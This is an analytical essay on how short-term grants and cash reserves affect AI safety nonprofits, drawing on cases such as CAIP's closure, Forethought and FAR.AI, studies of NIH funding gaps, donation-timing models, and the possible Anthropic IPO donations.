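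Recruiting therefore looked like the main obstacle, and Green-Lowe hired suitable people as fast as he could find them. The team reached its full size of ten in January 2025. Then CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May it was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left, so it would have to lay everyone off at the end of the month.

Green-Lowe insisted that this wasn't a planning failure, because ten people had seemed modest given the money available in 2024. But an hour's work had brought in only the first year of each salary, and CAIP had no firm promise of the second. To wait eight months for SFF and still have three months of money to close down, CAIP would have needed about $1.5 million in the bank when it reached full size.

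The grants CAIP was hoping for in May would also have come too late. The Future of Life Institute was due to announce its grants in June, SFF would probably not pay until September or October, and a third possible grant might arrive at the end of the year. CAIP needed more than $530,000 to keep its team together from the start of June to the end of September. Even if all five possible sources gave generously, Green-Lowe expected CAIP to start 2026 with no runway.

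CAIP's legal status probably limited its funding options. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. A former staff member pointed out that many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to such groups.

The short runway affected staff before the money ran out. Green-Lowe encouraged them to look for other jobs, and he expected to have to replace some of them even if new donors rescued the organization. He didn't think he could save money by paying less, because the lower salaries CAIP offered in 2024 had attracted candidates with "serious and obvious problems". He also didn't see which jobs he could cut, since two lobbyists already covered all 535 members of Congress.

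CAIP's work also needed more time than CAIP had. Green-Lowe said that a donor who pays for a research paper can expect to see it within months, whereas Congress may do nothing about an issue for years. He wanted CAIP to have proposals and contacts ready for whenever Congress decided to act. CAIP had built a network of student groups at 25 colleges and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that fall.

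The appeal failed, and Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that CAIP was closing for lack of funding, though he left open a small chance that new donations would revive it. In their last normal week, staff finished a podcast episode and an estimate of what CAIP's proposed law would cost. One of them later compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a similar group. This saved some of the work, but the relationships CAIP had built in 406 meetings with congressional offices would be much harder to hand over.

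The former staff member's account of the closure differs from Green-Lowe's. The staff member wrote that CAIP's most significant mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left gaps in technical expertise. CAIP had to restructure, and two founding members left early, partly because staff disagreed about its direction. The staff member first blamed funders' general dislike of advocacy, but gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes after talking to people who knew the funders. The staff member still thought that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups.

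In the discussion of Apart's appeal, one commenter reported that several funders who were willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy had considered CAIP and declined for "actual reasons". Green-Lowe wrote that none of the funders who declined had given him a specific criticism. Both could be right, because funders often keep their reasons to themselves. Without knowing those reasons, CAIP couldn't fix whatever had worried the funders before the money ran out.

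The two explanations may also be connected. Donors gave quickly in 2024 and Green-Lowe hired as fast as he could, so the quick funding may have contributed to the poor hires that later discouraged funders. If those donors had spread the same money over two years, CAIP would have had to hire more slowly and could have learned more from its first few employees.

### Forethought recruits with a year of money

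Forethought studies how society could handle the arrival of AI much more capable than people. In October 2025 it advertised for researchers and expected to hire at least three. It had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 at its basic budget. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked donors for $3.9 million to expand and keep going until June 2027.

| | Basic budget | Expansion budget |
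|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2026 | $4.1m | $5.1m |
| Full-time staff (or equivalent) | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| New money needed to reach June 2027 | $2.4m | $3.9m |
| Existing money runs out | Mid-December 2026 | Early October 2026 |

The early October date is an estimate that assumes even spending from January 1. Expanding without raising any money would have shortened Forethought's runway by about two months. Anyone hired to start in March 2026 would have had about seven months of assured salary, or nine if Forethought had kept to its basic budget.

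Forethought's leader wrote in *Forethought has room for more funding* that the group might soon want to make more job offers or research grants than it could pay for. Longview and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, had both endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to other donors. But Good Ventures, which pays for many of Coefficient's recommended grants, had decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences, so Coefficient's endorsement didn't guarantee more money for salaries. The private donors who liked this unusual work weren't giving enough to easily cover the shortfall.

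Forethought was still recruiting the following summer. Applications for an operations job closed on August 16, 2026, and researchers could express interest at any time, according to its *Careers* page. A group with only four months of money left would be unlikely to advertise a new operations job, so Forethought had probably raised more by then. It isn't clear how many researchers it had hired over the winter, or whether it turned away anyone it wanted. This is good evidence that groups have to recruit under a funding deadline, but not that Forethought lost any hires because of the deadline.

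### FAR.AI plans for 2028

FAR.AI was in a much stronger position in January 2026, after securing more than $30 million in commitments the year before. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, open a technical governance team, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold three Alignment Workshops a year instead of two. FAR.AI promised researchers "competitive, long-term positions" and wanted to build programs that would outlast any one funding cycle.

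FAR.AI's goals extended to 2028, by which time it hoped to achieve three to five major technical breakthroughs and influence the safety standards of leading AI companies. But nobody can schedule breakthroughs, and an organization can set distant goals without the money to pursue them. When CAIP had a month of money left, Green-Lowe still had plans for the fall. FAR.AI's hiring plan is better evidence of how far ahead it could plan, because it had the money to start hiring.

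The announcement doesn't say how many years the commitments cover, so it is less certain how long that money will last. If each researcher cost $20,000 a month, as in our example group, 30 researchers would cost $7.2 million a year, and $30 million would last about four years. FAR.AI also has to pay for events and fellowships, so its runway is probably a good deal shorter.

FAR.AI's plans also don't isolate the effect of grant length, because FAR.AI received much more money than Apart or CAIP, from a wider range of funders. It might have made similar plans with $30 million in one-year grants, though it would have had more trouble promising long-term jobs.

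### Whether groups avoid long projects

None of these groups named a multi-year study that it had turned down because a grant was too short. The evidence that short-term funding affects which projects groups choose is mostly indirect.

Sometimes restrictions on how a nonprofit can spend its money limit its projects more than the length of its runway does. In mid-2025, ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, had funding for the coming year, but only for its work on AI policy (ALTER, 2025). It also earned unrestricted income from contracts, without which it would probably have had to drop its other projects.

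The former CAIP staff member argued that grantmakers favor groups that can show immediate, concrete results, which puts ambitious work with slow and scattered effects at a disadvantage. That seems plausible for lobbying, where a group may spend two years on meetings before a bill passes. But the staff member was a lobbyist whose organization had just closed, which may have biased this view.

Slow work can still attract funding, at least when donors already know the researchers. One example is Vanessa Kosoy's team, which does mathematical research on AI alignment that may take years to be useful. The team used to be part of ALTER, but it became a separate organization in 2025 and received additional support.

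Short grants may affect small choices more than large ones. A group that believes in a five-year research agenda probably won't abandon it because a grant lasts a year, but it may start with the parts that will produce a paper before the next application and put off building tools that would help only in the third year. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because the group would still be working on the same agenda.

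### What the published accounts leave out

Apart and CAIP were appealing for money, so they had reason to make a refusal sound as damaging as possible. CAIP did close within weeks. Apart had warned that it would have to disband its team without enough money, but it kept going with fewer staff and held what it called the largest AI safety hackathon to date.

Published accounts miss some cases, because a group that closes may not explain why and few directors write about a job they decided not to advertise. Apart said that other AI safety organizations had faced similar funding cliffs from 2023 to 2025, but it didn't name them. These gaps make the problem look smaller than it is. But well-funded groups that hire easily also have little reason to write about their runway, which gives groups in trouble too much weight in the published accounts. We can't tell from these accounts how common the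 problem is.

None of the four groups described anyone who declined a job because its funding was short-term. The best evidence that short-term funding puts people off comes from people like S. E. Montgomery, who moved away from grant-funded work partly for job security. Groups could learn more by asking everyone who turns down an offer whether the length of funding affected the decision.

The effects of short funding are also hard to separate from the effects of poor work. If a funder refuses a group because it thinks the work is weak, it may have been willing to accept the lost jobs. Apart seems to have lost its renewal mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money, though Apart is the only source for this. Doubts about quality probably played a larger part in CAIP's closure. A three-year grant in 2024 would have kept CAIP open into 2027, but it would also have committed the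 funder to a team that several others later declined to support. Whether that would have been good depends on whether those other funders judged CAIP correctly.

I think CAIP would have gained more from an early warning than from a longer grant. If funders had explained their doubts in late 2024, Green-Lowe could have stopped hiring at six or seven people and used the savings to address those doubts.

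### What records of scientists add

The study of NIH laboratories by Tham and colleagues avoids two of these problems. It uses official records instead of appeals, and the NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study, so people can't have left because weak projects were permanently denied renewal. Weaker applications may have waited longer for approval, but the comparison with similar laboratories reduces this concern.

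In laboratories with a single grant, the 40% rise in the share of staff without a US job implies an increase from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. For laboratories of ten people, that would be one extra person without a US job for about every three laboratories with a funding gap. Tham and colleagues estimate that funding delays account for about 5% of all US nonemployment in their data.

The figure of one person in three laboratories understates the loss of skilled staff, because it leaves out anyone who moved to another job in the United States, such as the technician who left before the money came. Most researchers who left an AI safety group would probably go to AI companies, universities or other nonprofits, so a study that counted only people without US jobs would miss them.

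The paper also quotes a laboratory manager who had useful skills but found it very hard to get a stable job. The manager worked full-time for one scientist for four years on money from about half a dozen grants. A scientist can therefore employ someone for years on short grants, but that person may never feel secure.

The related study *Science, interrupted*, which uses spending records from 31 universities, found that funding delays reduced research activity and that having more grants lessened the effect. It also reports that scientists usually try to avoid a gap by applying for renewal one to two years before a grant ends. A scientist with a five-year grant would still have at least three years of work to describe, but a group with a one-year grant would have to apply on the first day, with no work to describe.

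Scientists sometimes face much longer gaps. *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators* (Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2023) covers 39,944 researchers who had received 220,131 NIH awards. When they had a funding gap, it typically lasted two to three years. Those with more NIH funding had fewer and shorter gaps, probably partly because stronger scientists win more grants. A professor whose university pays most of their salary may be able to wait that long and then rebuild a laboratory, but a nonprofit that pays everyone from grants would need two to three years of reserves to last as long. Of the groups described here, only MIRI aims to hold that much.

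## Reserves and long plans when advanced AI may arrive soon

In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that the next few years might be an especially important window for its work, but it also wanted to keep two years of spending in the bank. Holding that much in reserve seems to conflict with making use of the window. If AI able to transform the economy and society arrives in 2029, any money a safety group still holds may be useless, and the group will have missed the chance to hire more researchers in 2027. The conflict is sharpest for people with short timelines, who expect such AI within a few years.

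### When to give and how much to keep

A donor decides when to give money and the group decides how quickly to spend it, so a donor can give early to a group that spends slowly. If someone gives $4.8 million today to our group, which spends $200,000 a month, the group will take two years to spend it but can offer two-year contracts this week.

If advanced AI arrives in three years, a group that holds two years of spending and raises nothing more will have spent it all by then. Money goes unused only if the group keeps topping up its balance. A group that spends $200,000 a month and always holds 24 months of spending would have $4.8 million left when AI arrived, enough to pay 20 researchers for a year at $20,000 a month each. If it always held eight months of spending, enough to cover the wait for a funding decision and a wind-down, it would have $1.6 million left. The extra $3.2 million held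 in reserve would pay one researcher for about 13 years.

### Why money may be worth more now

Coefficient Giving argued in September 2026 that "organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It expects new donors to enter the field and wants groups to be ready to use those donors' money well.

Suppose advanced AI arrives in 36 months and a nonprofit takes four months to fill a job. If it receives $640,000 today, it can employ one researcher for the remaining 32 months. If it receives the same money in two years, a new researcher would have only eight months to work. The nonprofit could pay four people for those eight months, but four newcomers probably wouldn't get as far as one person who had spent nearly three years on a problem.

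New organizations need even more time. Carol N (2026) points out in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that they have to work out what to do and build trust among their staff and with outsiders. She adds that donors who give now can see what works before they give larger sums. Some individual donors already act on similar reasoning. Kaufman (2026) writes in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* that his household drew on savings to give away 81% of its income in 2025, partly to help organizations prepare for later money.

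Coefficient's argument is about when groups receive money, so it supports longer commitments as well as larger ones, but it doesn't imply that a group should spend all its reserves. Coefficient has also encouraged its strongest grantees to spend more on computing and salaries, which shortens their runway unless their grants grow too. If our group raised its spending by a quarter without new money, its runway would fall from 12 months to 9.6.

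### Why a donor or a group might hold back

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks large donors should keep most of their money for now. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson suggest that a donor's investments might grow 10 to 100 times in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves extremely fast. AI workers could also replace scarce human researchers, so organizations would no longer need months to hire.

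According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She thinks 30–50% would be better, because many future donors already hold AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, other donors' giving may rise too, and a donor who waited would still supply only a small part of the total. She also doubts that people will have much influence left by the time AI can do all the work.

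MacAskill's case for waiting depends heavily on whether AI removes the need for calendar time. He worries that it may not, because learning to give money away well may require real-world experience that no amount of AI labor can speed up. He also thinks this case is much weaker for small donors.

None of this gives a nonprofit much reason to hold large reserves. A donor who waits can later support whichever group looks best, but a nonprofit can spend its savings only on its own work. It also needs its reserve as soon as a grant isn't renewed, so it can't sensibly risk that money on AI shares.

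MIRI says two years of reserves let it hire more confidently and start teams and projects with long time horizons, without fundraising crowding out its other work. Reserves also matter because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a group that spent everything by 2028 would be little help if the critical year turned out to be 2033. Coefficient has a team planning for transformative AI within a few years, but its other AI teams hedge across different arrival dates, and the head of its AI work thinks most of that work is worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off.

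Opportunities may also appear suddenly. In the discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), Jackson Wagner suggested that it will be clearer what needs doing once AI is visibly transforming the economy, though by then many others will have noticed too. A group with spare cash could start on a new problem within days, when it might otherwise have to wait five months for a grant.

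### What a reserve costs on short timelines

Short timelines make holding a reserve riskier, because unspent money is more likely to end up useless. They also make interruptions more harmful. If only the next 36 months matter, a group that loses its team and takes nine months to rebuild has lost a quarter of that time.

A rough calculation shows how the two effects compare. Suppose money becomes worthless when transformative AI arrives, and the chance of arrival is the same every year. If the median forecast is M years away, the chance that AI hasn't arrived a year from now is (1/2)^(1/M). A dollar of work this year is then worth more than a dollar of work next year by this proportion:

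Premium on work done now = 2^(1/M) − 1

The table applies this premium to a six-month reserve of $1.2 million. As before, the chance that a renewal fails or comes very late is 20% each year. The last column shows how much of the group's work the reserve would have to save in that case to be worth keeping.

| Median time until AI arrives | Premium on work done now | Yearly cost of the reserve | Work it must save |
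|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 10% | $125,000 | 3 months |
| 3 years | 26% | $312,000 | 8 months |
| 2 years | 41% | $497,000 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 100% | $1.2m | 30 months |

A group that loses most of its staff could easily lose eight months of work while it finds money, recruits and trains new people. So a six-month reserve looks worthwhile on a three-year timeline and doubtful on a two-year one. On a one-year timeline, it is hard to justify holding more than the group would need to pay for closing down. These conclusions depend on the 20% figure, so a group with four reliable funders would need less protection, and one waiting on a single doubtful renewal would need more.

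Each extra month of reserves protects against a less likely event, so a second year of savings is much harder to justify as insurance than the first six months. It may still make sense if the nonprofit needs the money for a two-year project that no funder will commit to in advance.

### Models of how fast funders should spend

Researchers have built mathematical models of a related choice, how quickly donors should spend their combined wealth on AI safety. In the model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Dickens, 2021), donors start with a fixed, shared sum. Once a decade, they choose how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives at an unknown date.

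If the donors have paid for enough research by that date, humanity survives and they can spend what is left on other good things; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough. The value of the leftover money rises with its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. The best plan maximizes the expected value, counting extinction as zero.

With a median AGI date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. On a 100-year timeline, donors would spend nothing for the first 50 years and about 1% a year after that. Even on a ten-year timeline, the best rate is only 5% a year, falling to 1–2% if AGI still hasn't arrived.

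*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) reached a very different answer. Its model has a single funder with $4 billion, which grows at 20% a year at first and more slowly later. The funder buys safety research and influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Spending twice as much in one year produces less than twice as much of either. Influence can also become more expensive as others compete for it.

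In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance of success at that point. It adds up the results, with a 2% yearly discount for other disasters, and searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

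The table shows the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median AGI date | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated in 2022 that funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year on AI risk. In their model, a hard safety problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far away. With plenty of time, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the point where extra spending sharply raises the chance of success.

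Much of the difference between the two models probably comes from how they value money left over after AGI arrives. In Dickens's model, leftover money is valuable, so spending on research has a cost even when it works. Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success, so leftover money is worth nothing. When Dickens made the same assumption in an earlier draft, the best plan was to spend a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it at once.

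Dickens's newer model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), is closer to Cook and Corlouer's. He assumes that his money won't matter after AI transforms the world, and he tries to spread his donations evenly until then. If he thought AI was equally likely to transform the world in five years or in ten, he would plan half his money for each case, giving 15% of his starting wealth a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a median of seven years and a wide range of possible dates, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. He advises recalculating before every donation.

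The models also differ in how quickly donors can spend money well. In the 2021 model, donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly, so waiting does little harm. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder gets less for each dollar when it spends a lot in one year, which favors starting early. Their model is closer to the experience of groups that need months to hire one person.

Their model also allows for a warning shortly before AGI arrives. In one version, a funder that can spend 10% of its money in the last six months does 36% better than one that gets no warning. That figure is doubtful, because the model's value for late spending appears to depend on whether the user counts money in dollars or millions. In the 2025 discussion, Cook himself called "dumping" money at the last minute a bit silly, though he still favored a higher spending rate.

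The better supported point may be that waiting too long to spend is a worse mistake than spending too soon. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared funders who were nearly certain of the wrong timeline. Correcting the timeline improved the outcome by 40% for a funder who expected AGI too late and by 20% for one who expected it too soon. These numbers come from the same model and depend on the same guesses.

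A single organization can't use any of these models to work out how much cash to hold. If our group spent 5% of its savings each year, it would need 20 years of runway. Even at 35%, the fastest rate in the table, it would need almost three years. By comparison, MIRI spends about half of its target reserve each year, and a group with 12 months of cash spends all of its cash in a year. The models also leave out waits for funding decisions, notice pay, and staff leaving when a grant is late.

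### Money that donors haven't yet promised

Many nonprofits now expect a large influx of money from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The company began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of possible donations, which the table values at the closing share price on November 23.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
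|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $70bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118bn | Up to a year after the stock market launch, with some shares free earlier |

The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but Anthropic's own filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Employees may put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement. Some could have given sooner, since Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

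The value also changes with the share price. The first two sources were worth about $156 billion early on the first day of trading and $144 billion two trading days later. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what Manifund expects the main AI safety funders to give in 2026. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) mentions recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and reports that skeptics question how much money donors will have available to give.

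Even at half their present value, Anthropic shares could pay for far more AI safety work than the field now does. A small group should probably worry less about a fall in the share price than about the money arriving late or going to other causes. It should also check whether its existing funders depend on the same shares. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's main funders, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that Moskovitz and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. A fall in AI shares could therefore reduce what both existing and new donors can give.

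Similarly, MIRI says a downturn in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced giving from donors with crypto wealth, who had supported it strongly in boom years. Prices were down for much of the last quarter of 2025, when MIRI ran its fundraiser. The size of the effect is unclear, since the fundraiser was still MIRI's largest.

A group can prepare for new donors without spending money it doesn't have. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs recipients to have mobile phones. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly secured investment this year for a supply chain that could provide many more phones. GiveDirectly's chief executive is cautiously optimistic but says he can't foresee what will happen. Our group could similarly write job descriptions and get to know good candidates before any donor signs.

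### A plan that grows as pledges are signed

Suppose our group starts 2027 with $2.4 million and applies to its main funder for another $2.4 million, expecting an answer at the end of May. An Anthropic employee hopes to give it $1.2 million in shares once she is free to, which should be by mid-May. The group wants to hire more researchers at $20,000 a month each. Its board will allow hiring only when cash and signed pledges cover 12 months of spending, including the new salaries.

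On January 1, the group has exactly 12 months of money, so it hires nobody. By June 1, it has $1.4 million left, and its next step depends on who has signed.

| Signed by June 1 | Money available | Most people it may hire | Runway after hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.4m | None | 7 months |
| The employee | $2.6m | None | 13 months |
| The main funder | $3.8m | 5 | 12.7 months |
| Both | $5.0m | 10 | 12.5 months |

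The employee's gift would pay five researchers for a year, but on its own it doesn't allow the group to hire even one, because it only replaces money the group spent while waiting. The gift could also shrink. If she planned to give shares worth $1.2 million at the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, they were worth $1.08 million two trading days later.

If the group had instead hired five people on January 1, they would have done 25 months of work between them by June 1. But the group would have only $900,000 left, exactly three months of its higher spending. With no new funding signed, it would have to start closing that day, while the cautious group could keep looking for money until the end of September.

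Even under the cautious plan, the group could interview candidates in April and May and tell them that the jobs depend on a grant. If interviews take two of the four months needed to fill a job, new researchers could then start in August instead of October. Forethought did something similar when it recruited with one budget it could already pay for and a larger one that depended on donors.

A board with short timelines could lower the limit from 12 months to 10. The group could then hire two people on January 1 and get ten more person-months of research done by June. If no funder had signed by then, it would have to start closing at the end of July, two months sooner than under the stricter rule. The extra research seems worth the risk of closing earlier for a group that expects transformative AI within three years and has several funders to try, but not for a group with only one funder.
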